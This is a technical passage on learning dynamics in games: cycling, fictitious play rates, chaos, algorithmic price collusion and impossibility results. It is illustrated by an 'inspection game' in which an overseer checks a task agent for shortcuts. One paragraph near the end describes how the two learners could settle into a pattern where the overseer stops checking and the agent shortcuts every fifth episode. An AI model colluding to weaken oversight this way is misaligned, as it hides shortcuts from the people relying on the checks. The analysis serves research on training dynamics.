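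Most games have both parts, and even when S pulls inward, rotation limits how large the learning steps can be. Suppose the inspection game also penalised each agent for leaving its equilibrium probability, by adding −cx²/2 to the task agent's payoff and −cy²/2 to the overseer's. With infinitesimal steps, the pair would spiral in for any positive c. With simultaneous steps of size η, their distance from equilibrium is multiplied by √((1 − cη)² + 16η²) per step, which is below 1 only if η is less than 2c/(c² + 16). For c = 0.1 this limit is about 0.0125. If the agents did not affect each other, they would converge with any step size below 2/c = 20, so rotation cuts the largest workable step by a factor of about 1,600.

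A weakness of the split is that it depends on the scale of each agent's rewards, so a nonzero S does not necessarily mean that the game contains shared hill-climbing. If the task agent loses 9 for a checked shortcut in the inspection game, its slope becomes 1 − 10q and J has rows (0, −10) and (4, 0). S then has off-diagonal entries of −3, but the pair still follows closed ellipses, now around p = 1/4 and q = 1/10. These entries reflect how the distance from equilibrium rises and falls along an ellipse. Multiplying all the task agent's rewards by 0.4 makes S vanish again without changing any of that agent's best responses.

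*A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) makes this objection in general terms. The Jacobian depends on the coordinates used to describe the policies, and splitting it does not usually split the game into a potential game and a Hamiltonian game. The paper instead decomposes any game with finitely many actions into a potential game and a "harmonic" game, in which learning by exponential weights keeps returning to where it started. For neural networks, the Jacobian split still usefully describes the motion near one point, but the size of S does not measure how far the agents' interests agree.

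### Recurrence under other learning rules

Many rules for learning in games belong to a family called follow the regularised leader. Each agent keeps a running total of what every action would have earned. It plays the probabilities that maximise its expected total minus a penalty h, the regulariser, which favours spreading probability over several actions. If h is the negative entropy, each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total, and the rule is called multiplicative weights. In continuous time this becomes the replicator dynamics, which biologists use to model natural selection. If h is half the sum of squared probabilities, the rule behaves like gradient ascent with projection back onto the allowed probabilities.

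Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that the whole family cycles in continuous time. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, in which both agents play every action with positive probability. For almost every starting point, the policies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. The agents may even use different regularisers. The proof rests on two facts:

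- The motion preserves volume. An action's payoff depends only on what the other agent does, so an agent's running totals do not feed back on themselves. If many runs start from a small region of possible totals, measured as differences between actions, the region they occupy later may be stretched or folded but never shrinks. The runs therefore cannot all be closing in on one point.
- The motion conserves a quantity G, which keeps the differences between the totals within bounds.

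A theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 for the motion of planets then applies: motion that preserves volume and stays within bounds must keep returning. The conserved quantity is

G = Σ [h*(s) − s·π*], summed over the two agents,

where s is an agent's list of running totals, π* is its equilibrium policy, and h*(s) is the largest value of s·π − h(π) over all policies π. Under multiplicative weights, G equals the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from the equilibrium policies to the current ones, up to a constant. (The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.)

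In the inspection game, keeping G constant means keeping p(1 − p)³q(1 − q)³ constant. Under multiplicative weights, starting from p = 1/2 and q = 1/4, the shortcut rate falls to about 8% and returns to 50% on every lap. The loop is no longer a circle, and it never touches the edge of the square, because the product would be zero there. Both p and q still average 1/4. For q, this is because the logarithm of p/(1 − p) changes at the rate 1 − 4q and stays bounded, so 1 − 4q must average to zero.

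A policy network usually outputs scores, which a softmax function converts into probabilities. Ordinary policy gradients on those scores multiply the slope by an extra factor that depends on the agent's own probability. With one state and two actions, this changes the speed and shape of the loop but leaves it closed, and the same argument gives averages of 1/4. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues plotted several policy-gradient rules on matching pennies, a zero-sum game whose only equilibrium is for both agents to choose at random, in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018). The policies cycled, but the average policies converged in this game and in every other game they tried.

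The result of Mertikopoulos and colleagues extends beyond strictly zero-sum games. Multiplying each agent's payoffs by a positive number or shifting them by a constant distorts the trajectories but leaves them recurrent. If the game has no interior equilibrium, the agents gradually stop playing actions that appear in no equilibrium, then keep cycling among the rest. Play can converge to a single point only if the game's equilibrium is unique and involves no randomness.

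Low regret does not stop the policies from circling. In the same paper, an agent that uses one of these rules in continuous time has an average regret of at most a constant divided by the elapsed time, whatever the other agent does. This is about as strong as a regret guarantee gets.

### Fictitious play

Developers who train two models in turns often take many steps with one before switching to the other. If each phase in the inspection game runs to convergence, the pair moves from corner to corner of the square as each model learns its best response to the other. With phases of equal length, the four corners average to p = q = 1/2, which is not the equilibrium. So the average does not converge to the equilibrium for some learning rules that cycle.

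Fictitious play repairs the average by changing what each agent responds to. George Brown proposed it around 1950 as a way to compute equilibria. In every round, each agent plays a best response to the frequencies with which the other has used its actions in all previous rounds. If i(t) and j(t) are the actions in round t, the rule for agent 1 is

i(t + 1) = a best response to the frequencies of j(1), …, j(t),

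and likewise for agent 2. This is follow the regularised leader with the regulariser removed, so every choice is a single action and changes come as abrupt switches.

In the inspection game, suppose the first round is a shortcut without a check, and that when indifferent, the task agent complies and the overseer does not check. The overseer then checks for 7 rounds in a row, does not check for 29, checks for 15 and does not check for 50. Streaks of each kind lengthen because a longer record takes more rounds to shift. After all 102 rounds, the task agent has taken the shortcut 25.5% of the time and the overseer has checked 21.6% of the time. Both frequencies are approaching 25%, even though each agent still plays a single action with certainty in every round.

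Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every zero-sum game the exploitability of the two frequencies goes to zero, however the agents break ties. Her theorem also covers the inspection game, because fictitious play uses only best responses and the inspection game has the same best responses as a zero-sum game. Outside such special classes, even the frequencies may never settle, as Lloyd Shapley showed with a three-action game in the 1960s.

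*Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) describes how fictitious play led to fictitious self-play, in which reinforcement learning supplies approximate best responses to past opponents, and then to the system that reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft. A developer who trains a defender against a pool of all earlier attackers is doing something similar, so the speed of fictitious play matters in practice.

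### How slow fictitious play can be

Robinson's proof implies a bound on the speed of convergence. In a game with m actions for one agent and n for the other, exploitability after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For two agents with ten actions each, the exponent is −1/18, so halving the bound takes 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, in which case halving the bound would always take only four times as many rounds.

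Rock-paper-scissors shows why exploitability can fall as t^(-1/2). *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) describes the pattern of play when both agents break ties in the same fixed order. They play the first action once, the second 3 times, the third 5 times, the first 7 times, and so on through the odd numbers, so after t rounds they have switched about √t times. The total that the best action would have earned against the whole history rises only at switches, by less than 1 per switch on average, so it grows in proportion to √t. Exploitability is twice this total divided by t, which is 4/(3√t) at the end of every third streak.

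Fictitious play is slower in a game where the largest total grows faster than √t. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found this growth in a simple game where each agent picks one of n actions and the first agent wins 1 from the second if they match. Their sequence of play has exploitability proportional to t^(−1/n). They build this sequence by induction, repeatedly embedding slow play of the game with n − 1 actions in the game with n actions.

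However, the construction needs an adversary to break the frequent ties between best responses in the most harmful way. Daskalakis and Pan therefore split the conjecture in two. They had refuted the strong version, which allows any tie-breaking, but left open the weak version, in which a fixed or random rule breaks ties. Their preliminary simulations with random tie-breaking suggested Karlin's rate, both in this game and in games with random payoffs. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono later confirmed his rate for the matching game when each agent always breaks ties by its own fixed ranking of actions.

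Wang disproved the weak version in 2025 with a game that has ten actions per agent, in which no ties occur after the first round and exploitability still shrinks only as t^(−1/3). The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. The agents play in one copy for a long time, then move to the next, and return to the first after the third. The links between the copies cancel much of the earlier progress, so each visit raises the largest total almost as if play were starting afresh. After k visits, about k³ rounds have passed and the total has reached the order of k². Dividing the total by the number of rounds gives about 1/k, which is of order t^(−1/3). Wang used a brute-force search to find payoffs that produce this timing.

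Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that no single polynomial rate of convergence holds for all zero-sum games. For every whole number k from 2 upward, they construct a zero-sum game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per agent in which exploitability shrinks as t^(−1/k), again with no ties after the first round. Their first game is rock-paper-scissors with one added action. Each later game keeps the previous one intact and adds an action that ends a long stretch of play in it. Further actions then restore the relative totals, so that another stretch can begin from a higher level. With 20 actions the rate is t^(−1/4). With 76 it is t^(−1/8), so halving exploitability takes 256 times as many rounds. Abernethy and colleagues developed the construction with the help of AI models and checked it in the proof language Lean.

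These are carefully constructed worst cases, and they do not imply that fictitious play is slow in a typical game. Abernethy and colleagues list two families in which Karlin's rate holds under suitable tie-breaking and starting conditions: generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors, and games like the matching game in which each match can have its own positive prize. Nobody has yet characterised the games that have this property. It is also unknown whether games with n actions can converge as slowly as Robinson's bound allows, since the new games reach only an exponent of about 1/√n.

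Much of fictitious play's slowness comes from moving in discrete rounds. Markakis and Santorinaios note that a continuous-time version converges at a rate of 1/T. In the ordinary version, each new best response gets a weight of 1/(t + 1) in the running average. They instead choose the weight that reduces exploitability most. This rule alone can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can reach a tie where the best weight is zero. Setting a small minimum weight prevents this and gives a 1/T rate, with a constant that depends on the game. The result is still a mixture of past best responses, so it has the same storage problem as any averaged policy.

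### When the average keeps moving too

Robinson's theorem guarantees that the frequencies approach the set of equilibria. If there is only one equilibrium, as in the inspection game, they must converge to it, but if there are many, they can approach the set without converging to any one of them. Moon (2026) proves in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that in some games the frequencies cannot converge to a single equilibrium.

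His smallest example gives agent 1 two actions and agent 2 three. Agent 2 pays agent 1 the following amounts:

| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays M | Agent 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays U | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Agent 1 plays D | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Agent 2 can always limit its loss to 1/4 by playing R. Agent 1 is at equilibrium whenever it plays U with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, because neither L nor M then gives agent 2 a smaller loss than R.

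While the frequency of U is strictly inside this range, agent 2 always plays R. Both of agent 1's actions earn the same payoff against R, so its running totals for the two actions rise equally and it repeats the same best response until the frequency leaves the range. Agent 2 then switches to L or M, which eventually makes agent 1 switch actions, and the frequency moves back through the range. The total number of rounds must triple for the frequency to go from 1/4 to 3/4, so the swings take longer and longer but do not get smaller. In Moon's simulation of 10,000 rounds, the frequency of U kept swinging between about 1/4 and 3/4.

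The general theorem concerns one agent's frequencies and needs the following conditions:

- Neither agent has an action that is strictly worse than some alternative whatever the other does. (Fictitious play eventually abandons such actions, so this costs little generality.)
- The agent's equilibrium policies fill a region of positive size among all its possible policies. In a two-action game this means an interval, and with three actions it means an area.
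- Every one of these equilibrium policies gives positive probability to all of the agent's actions.
- The agent's starting frequencies lie outside the region, which includes the usual case of a start with no history.

The frequencies then cannot converge to any point, whatever the tie-breaking rule. In the interior of the region, this follows from the inertia just described. Moon shows that on the boundary, agent 2's occasional departures from its equilibrium action unbalance agent 1's totals, so some of agent 1's actions stop being best responses and their frequencies cannot hold steady.

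Games with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost always have a single equilibrium, so the theorem does not apply to them. Structured rewards, such as whole numbers or pass/fail, more easily produce a whole region of equilibria. In such a game, exploitability still goes to zero, and a developer who tracks only exploitability would correctly report convergence, even though the average policy depends on when training stops. In Moon's example, two runs that differ only in length could produce equilibrium policies that play U a quarter of the time in one run and three quarters of the time in the other.

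## Limit cycles and chaos when interests only partly conflict

In the inspection game, the averages settle because the game has the same best responses as a zero-sum game. Most games with three or more actions per agent don't share their best responses with any zero-sum game. In these games, the averages may also keep moving, and learners may drift away from an equilibrium even if they start very close to it.

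### Shapley's game

Lloyd Shapley published the classic example in 1964. Each of two agents picks A, B or C. Agent 1 gets 1 if the picks match. Agent 2 gets 1 if its pick is one letter ahead of Agent 1's (B against A, C against B or A against C). Both get 0 in the other three combinations, so the agents compete over who wins but share an interest in avoiding those combinations. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to pick uniformly at random, which gives each of them 1/3 on average.

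Suppose both agents use fictitious play, begin with A and repeat their last action when they are indifferent. Agent 1 then copies agent 2's most frequent action so far, and agent 2 plays one letter ahead of agent 1's most frequent action. After the first round, agent 2 moves to B. Agent 1 stays at A until agent 2 has played B more often than A, and then follows. Agent 2 stays at B until agent 1 has also played B more often than A, and then moves on to C. The chase continues in the same way through C and back to A:

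| Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays | Who wins | Rounds in lap 1 | Rounds in lap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Agent 1 | 1 | 29 |
| A | B | Agent 2 | 2 | 44 |
| B | B | Agent 1 | 4 | 66 |
| B | C | Agent 2 | 7 | 98 |
| C | C | Agent 1 | 12 | 145 |
| C | A | Agent 2 | 19 | 214 |

As in the inspection game, the runs lengthen as the history grows. From the fifth run onward, each run is 3 rounds longer than the previous run and the run three places back combined. Run lengths therefore grow by a factor that approaches 1.466, the solution of θ³ = θ² + 1. Each lap eventually takes about 9.9 times as long as the one before, so the latest lap makes up about 90% of the history and the average never settles. Agent 1 has played A 64% of the time after 118 rounds, 12% after 641 rounds and 60% after 1,419 rounds. In the long run, this frequency keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%. Shapley's argument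 does not depend on how the agents break ties, and it needs only small changes if they move in turns.

Both agents do better in this cycle than at the equilibrium, because one of them wins every round. After 641 rounds, agent 1 has won 257 (40%) and agent 2 has won 384 (60%). The best fixed actions in hindsight would have won 263 and 390 rounds, so both agents have very little regret. The joint record of play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though neither agent's action frequencies converge.

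Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, explain why two-action games avoid this problem. They track the agents' running totals in a continuous-time version of fictitious play. In a two-action game like the inspection game, a lap has four steps and returns the totals, measured as differences between actions, to their starting values. Laps therefore stay the same length, and each one makes up a smaller share of the growing history. In a longer cycle, each step corresponds to a matrix that converts the totals at the start of the step into the totals at its end, and the product of these matrices describes a whole lap. If the cycle is stable, meaning that nearby trajectories are drawn into it, the largest eigenvalue of this product is above 1, so the totals grow by a constant factor per lap.

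Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that a cycle is stable under this dynamic exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamics, the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights. Replacing abrupt best responses with smooth updates therefore does not remove Shapley's cycle. Nor does the cycle depend on exact payoffs. In a graph whose nodes are pairs of actions, an arrow runs from one pair to another when one agent gains by making that switch alone. A cycle of arrows with no arrow leading out of it is stable whatever the sizes of the gains, and Shapley's class of games has such a cycle.

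Whether play converges can depend on how it starts, though. Shapley had each agent begin with a specific action. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022), Ganzfried instead started the agents with random mixed strategies in one game from Shapley's class. Play then converged to the equilibrium about a third of the time, less often than the title suggests.

### Why an equilibrium can repel gradient learners

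For gradient learning, the behaviour near a resting point depends on the Jacobian J, the matrix describing how each agent's slope changes with every parameter. The real part of each eigenvalue of J is the rate at which a displacement in the corresponding direction grows, or shrinks if it is negative. A nonzero imaginary part means that the displacement also rotates. The inspection game has eigenvalues of 4i and −4i, so displacements rotate without growing or shrinking.

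With one parameter per agent, J has rows (a, b) and (c, d). The entries a and d are the curvatures of the agents' payoffs in their own parameters, while b and c measure how each agent affects the other's slope. The eigenvalues of J have sum a + d and product ad − bc. At a differential Nash equilibrium, a and d are both negative, so the eigenvalues cannot both be positive. But if bc is larger than ad, the eigenvalues have opposite signs, and the equilibrium is a saddle that repels learners in the direction of the positive eigenvalue.

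For example, take the payoffs

u₁ = 2xy − x²/2 and u₂ = 2xy − y²/2,

where agent 1 controls x and agent 2 controls y. If either number is 0, the other agent's best choice is 0, so x = y = 0 is a Nash equilibrium. The slopes are 2y − x and 2x − y, and the eigenvalues are −3 and 1. If both numbers rise to 0.1, both slopes become 0.1, so both numbers keep rising. Each agent's own curvature pulls it back, but the other agent's movement pushes it outward twice as hard. Only runs that start exactly on the line y = −x reach the equilibrium. Leaving is also good for both agents here, since each earns 1.5x² when y = x, so repulsion is not always a failure.

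The reverse mismatch arises because attraction constrains only the sum a + d. In the earlier example of a resting point that is not an equilibrium, the slopes were x − 2y and 2x − 3y, so a = 1 and d = −3. Their sum is negative and both eigenvalues are −1, so the point attracts learners.

Mazumdar and colleagues work out which of these mismatches each class of game allows. The table assumes small steps and equilibria with nonzero curvature:

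| Class of game | Can a Nash equilibrium repel learners? | Can learners settle at a point that is not an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | No | Yes |
| Potential | Yes | No |
| General-sum | Yes | Yes |

In a zero-sum game, b and c have opposite signs, so bc is never positive and ad − bc stays positive at an equilibrium. In a potential game, b = c, and the eigenvalues can both be negative only if a and d are negative. Noise does not make a repelling equilibrium attracting. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that learners with noisy but unbiased gradient estimates avoid saddles with probability 1 if the noise perturbs them in every direction and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

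### Policy gradients in linear quadratic games

These examples are small enough to look contrived. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, looked for the same problem in a standard setting from control theory. Two agents steer one system whose state z changes by the rule

z(t + 1) = A z(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t),

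where u₁ and u₂ are the agents' control inputs. Each agent's policy is linear, uᵢ = −Kᵢz, and training adjusts the numbers in Kᵢ. Each agent minimises its own cost, which is quadratic in the state and in its own input.

With a single agent, policy gradient converges to the optimal policy in this setting. With two agents and general costs, Mazumdar and colleagues prove that every resting point of the joint learning is a Nash equilibrium, if the starting states vary in every direction. But if an equilibrium is a saddle, it attracts the learners in some directions and repels them in others. Even when the starting policies are drawn at random from a tiny ball around such an equilibrium, learning has zero probability of converging to it.

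To find out how often this happens, they generated random games with two state variables and one control input per agent. Agent 1's cost depended mostly on the second state variable, while agent 2's put full weight on the first. For each setting of agent 2's costs and controls, they drew 1,000 matrices A with entries between 0 and 1, computed an equilibrium and checked its eigenvalues. Between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient almost surely avoids, depending on the setting. When agent 2's input directly moved only the second state variable, the share was at least 5% for every cost setting they tried. These percentages depend on how the games were drawn, so they don't estimate how common the problem is in practice, but they show that it can occur in games that weren't carefully constructed to produce it.

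Mazumdar and colleagues then trained agents in two of these games, starting close to the equilibrium and using a step size of 0.05. In both games the policies left the equilibrium and approached the same limit cycle from different starting points. The time averages of the policy parameters did not converge to the equilibrium either. In one game the four eigenvalues were −10.88, −2.02, 0.06 and 0.21, where positive values mean repulsion. At this step size, the fastest-shrinking part of a displacement loses more than half its length per update, while the fastest-growing part gains only about 1%. A training run could therefore appear to converge before it slowly moves away. Smaller steps would not remove the cycle, because it comes from the signs of the eigenvalues.

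### Chaos

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting point grow exponentially until the paths are unrelated. Gradient learning can be chaotic because an agent's slope can be almost any function of all the agents' parameters. Mazumdar and colleagues note that the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, describes gradient learning in a certain game with three agents. Two agents with one parameter each cannot be chaotic in continuous time, because paths in a plane cannot cross. This rules out chaos in the inspection game when steps are very small, but the argument does not extend to policies with more parameters.

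In 2002, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found that a simple reinforcement learning rule can produce chaos in rock-paper-scissors. According to *Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game*, the learning path could be simple or complex depending on where it started, and the zero-sum version was chaotic. This chaos is fairly benign because the paths still recur, as in other zero-sum games, and the agents' long-run average payoffs equal their equilibrium values, as *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* points out. The same paper describes more harmful chaos among agents whose interests are closely aligned and who learn with fixed step sizes. Those agents keep failing to coordinate their use of shared resources, and their average payoffs fall below the equilibrium level.

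To learn what happens in a typical game, Galla and Farmer drew payoffs at random in 2013 and let two agents learn. They varied the correlation between the agents' payoffs, which is −1 in a zero-sum game, and how quickly the agents forgot past payoffs. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, recover the same pattern and extend it to more agents:

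- If the agents forget quickly, learning settles at a single point, whatever the correlation. Forgetting keeps the running totals small, so the policies stay noisy, much as in a quantal response equilibrium.
- If they have long memories and mostly opposed interests, learning tends to cycle or become chaotic.
- If they have long memories and mostly shared interests, learning settles, but there are many possible resting points and the start determines which one the agents reach.

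The range of settings in which learning reliably converges shrinks toward zero as the number of agents grows. The theory is about games with very many actions, so it applies more to large policies than to small games like the inspection game.

In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025) studied these dynamics in deep reinforcement learning by training independent deep Q-networks on four two-agent games and a three-agent coordination task. They estimated the Lyapunov exponent, which is the rate at which nearby paths separate, and the dimension of the region where the parameters end up, which is about 0 for a point and 1 for a loop. The exponent was close to zero in every game except matching pennies, where it was 0.039 and the dimension was 1.15. They interpret this as cycling. Random exploration also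 drives nearby paths apart, so a small positive exponent is weak evidence of chaos.

When exploration in matching pennies fell to zero by the end of training, the parameters settled at a point. That point cannot be the equilibrium, because a Q-learner that never explores plays one action with certainty and the equilibrium requires randomising. Stability alone therefore does not show that the agents have found an equilibrium.

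### Pricing agents that settle above the competitive price

Some learners do converge, but not to the equilibrium of the one-shot game. The best-known case involves Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. As *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) recounts, Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learning agents setting prices for competing firms can keep prices above the competitive level. The agents were not programmed to collude, but their policies combined high prices with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

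The one-shot benchmark is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. High prices can also be an equilibrium when policies respond to past play, for the same reason that cooperation can be one in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It is harder to explain why learning would select the high-price equilibrium when the one-shot equilibrium is still available.

Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, answers it for actor-critic Q-learners, which keep a policy and a value estimate separately. Two firms repeatedly choose how much to produce, and larger total output makes a low price more likely. Both observe a state with two possible values and choose a quantity for each. Learning cannot settle on the one-shot equilibrium if

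|β + D| > 1,

where β is the slope of a firm's one-shot best response. D combines how strongly a firm's quantity affects the next state with how much the other firm's quantity affects its payoff. In a textbook market with straight-line demand and constant unit costs, β is −1/2, so the one-shot equilibrium becomes unstable if D is below −1/2 or above 3/2.

The value of D depends on what the policies observe. If the state is simply last period's price, the contributions from the two states cancel and D is 0, so the agents can learn the one-shot equilibrium. If instead a low price switches the state and a high price leaves it unchanged, the contributions add up, and D can be large enough to make the one-shot equilibrium unstable. This second rule also supports collusion. In one state the firms produce little, which keeps prices high. If the price falls anyway, they switch to the other state,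 where they punish each other by producing a lot until another low price switches them back. Overproducing in the collusive state makes punishment more likely, and underproducing during the punishment makes it last longer. In a simulation by Possnig, learners that started near the one-shot equilibrium moved close to the collusive one.

Later work questions how long these outcomes last. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) analyses two Q-learners that cannot condition on past prices. If they keep exploring at a very low rate, they spend almost all their time at the one-shot equilibrium in the long run, so high prices in simulations of such agents reflect insufficient learning. This result does not cover agents that remember past prices and can punish, but *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* raises a problem for those too. Researchers usually measure collusion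 after learning has effectively stopped, whereas a firm in a changing market would need its agent to keep exploring. Q-learners that keep exploring move between strategies indefinitely, so the paper measures collusion by the share of time that prices are above the competitive level.

High prices can also recur when the one-shot equilibrium is stable. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), two firms learn how their rival responds to them, and the average direction of learning leads to the one-shot equilibrium. Occasionally, however, both prices jump to near the monopoly level within a few periods and stay there for a while before the firms undercut each other step by step. There is some evidence that this is a practical concern in real markets. Possnig cites work by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by 28% after a critical mass of firms had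 adopted pricing algorithms. The rise alone does not show that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts.

The inspection game has a similar outcome if both policies can remember past episodes. Suppose the task agent takes the shortcut in every fifth episode, the overseer never checks, and any departure from this pattern makes both return permanently to p = q = 1/4. The task agent then averages 0.2 per episode and the overseer averages −0.8, compared with 0 and −1 at the one-shot equilibrium. With a discount factor above about 0.89, neither gains by breaking the pattern. No theorem predicts that learners would find this pattern, but if they did, both agents' rewards would rise while the overseer stopped checking and missed a shortcut in 20% of episodes.

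## Proven limits on learning rules that seek Nash equilibrium

Gradient steps, fictitious play and Q-learning all fail to reach a Nash equilibrium in some games. Another rule might still succeed in every game, so theorists have tried to prove that no rule in certain broad families can. Their theorems differ in whether a rule may use memory, randomness, unlimited computing time or the other agent's payoffs.

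### Rules that ignore the other agent's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if no agent's update depends on the other agents' payoffs. An agent may still observe what the others do. Independent policy-gradient learning and the replicator dynamics are both uncoupled. They prove that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. The theorem covers smooth, continuous-time rules whose updates depend only on the current policies. Convergence here means that small displacements from the equilibrium shrink exponentially.

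The inspection game shows why this is impossible. Suppose the task agent's shortcut rate follows dp/dt = F(p, q) and the overseer's checking rate follows dq/dt = G(p, q), where F may depend on the task agent's payoffs but not on the overseer's. Raising the overseer's loss for a missed shortcut from 4 to 5 moves the equilibrium to p = 1/5 and q = 1/4. A rule that converges in the new game must stop changing p at that point, so F(1/5, 1/4) = 0. The task agent's payoffs are the same in both games, so F(1/5, 1/4) = 0 in the original game too. Other losses move the equilibrium to other values of p while q stays at 1/4, so F(p, 1/4) = 0 for every p near 1/4. Therefore, when q = 1/4, the task agent does not correct small deviations of p from equilibrium under any such rule, just as it does not under gradient steps.

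By the same argument, varying the task agent's penalty shows that G(1/4, q) = 0 for every q near 1/4. Both diagonal entries of the Jacobian are therefore zero at the equilibrium, so its eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot both have negative real parts. This means the equilibrium cannot attract learners at an exponential rate.

A rule can avoid this limit by using the other agent's payoffs. In zero-sum and shared-reward games, an agent that knows its own payoffs already knows the other's, so barring it from using the other's payoffs has no effect. A rule can also avoid the limit by remembering earlier play. Memory adds variables beyond the two policies, and these can supply the negative diagonal entries that the policies lack.

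### Random search with memory

In a 2006 follow-up, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell prove that uncoupled rules can succeed if they combine random experimentation with some memory. If a game has a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), remembering the last two rounds is enough to reach one with probability 1.

Under one such rule, an agent repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and its action was a best response. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Once the agents have played an equilibrium twice in a row, no agent changes its action again. Until then, at least one agent keeps picking at random, and eventually they play an equilibrium twice in a row.

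This is closer to exhaustive search than to learning, because the agents use the payoffs only to decide when to stop. In a game with one pure equilibrium, two agents need about 10,000 rounds on average if they have ten actions each, and about 10²⁴ if they have a million each.

Remembering only one round is not enough in general. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) note in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* that counterexamples exist for every number of agents from three up. They also show that such games are rare when there are many agents with few actions each. Under their rule, each agent switches to its best response with a fixed probability each round and otherwise repeats its last action. Among games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, the rule reaches one in all but an exponentially small share. The result has little bearing on two agents with large action sets, and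 it does not bound how long convergence takes.

The inspection game has no pure equilibrium, so these agents would never settle in it. Regret testing, which Foster and Young proposed in 2006, can handle mixed equilibria. Each agent keeps its policy fixed for a long time, then checks whether some other action would have earned noticeably more. If so, it usually draws a new policy at random. With suitable settings, two such agents spend most of their time near an equilibrium, but they occasionally leave it and have to search again.

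### A game that defeats every continuous rule

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, drop the restriction on payoffs. Their theorem covers rules that use both agents' payoffs, and it does not require an update to benefit either agent. A rule only has to be deterministic, depend on nothing but the current pair of policies, and be continuous, so that nearby pairs move in nearly the same way. They prove that there is a game in which no such rule converges to precisely the set of Nash equilibria:

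| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The equilibria of this game form a closed loop with six sides. The corners are the action pairs (A, A), (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B) and (C, A), with agent 1's action first. Along each side, one agent shifts probability between two actions that give it the same payoff, and the other agent's action remains a best response.

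The set of all policy pairs has no holes, so this loop can shrink to a point without leaving the set. If a rule eventually carried every pair into a thin tube around the loop and kept it there, running the rule for long enough would carry every stage of the shrinking into the tube. The loop would then shrink to a point without leaving the tube, which is impossible because the tube has a hole in the middle. Some pairs must therefore stay away from the equilibria forever.

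Milionis and colleagues count a learning rule as convergent only if its chain recurrent pairs of policies are exactly the Nash equilibria. A pair is chain recurrent if the rule, helped by arbitrarily small nudges, can lead from it back to itself. In their game, every rule fails this requirement because it cycles, settles at a pair that is not an equilibrium, or moves away from some of the equilibria.

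The loop depends on exact ties between payoffs. Almost any small change to the payoffs makes the game non-degenerate, with finitely many separate equilibria. For every non-degenerate game, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that does converge. It picks one equilibrium in advance and moves play straight toward it from any starting point, at a speed proportional to exploitability. Exploitability is zero at every equilibrium, so play that starts at another equilibrium stays there. In the inspection game, this rule would take p and q directly to 1/4. However, it is hardly a learning rule, because someone has to compute the equilibrium before the first step.

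The impossibility returns for approximate equilibria. A pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if neither agent can gain more than a small ε by switching. In the game above, these pairs form a thickened loop, which survives small changes to the payoffs. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the argument works for ε up to about 0.09, and it applies to a set of games with positive probability under random payoffs. However, it only excludes rules whose chain recurrent pairs are exactly the ε-equilibria, so a rule that passes through most of them on its way to one equilibrium is still possible.

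### PPAD and the cost of computing an equilibrium

Computing an equilibrium in advance can take a very long time, and complexity theorists describe this difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD. Its defining problem is end-of-line, which concerns a network of one-way arrows. Each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the network consists of separate lines and closed loops. Given a node where one line starts, the task is to find the end of any line or the start of another. A solution always exists because the given line has to end somewhere.

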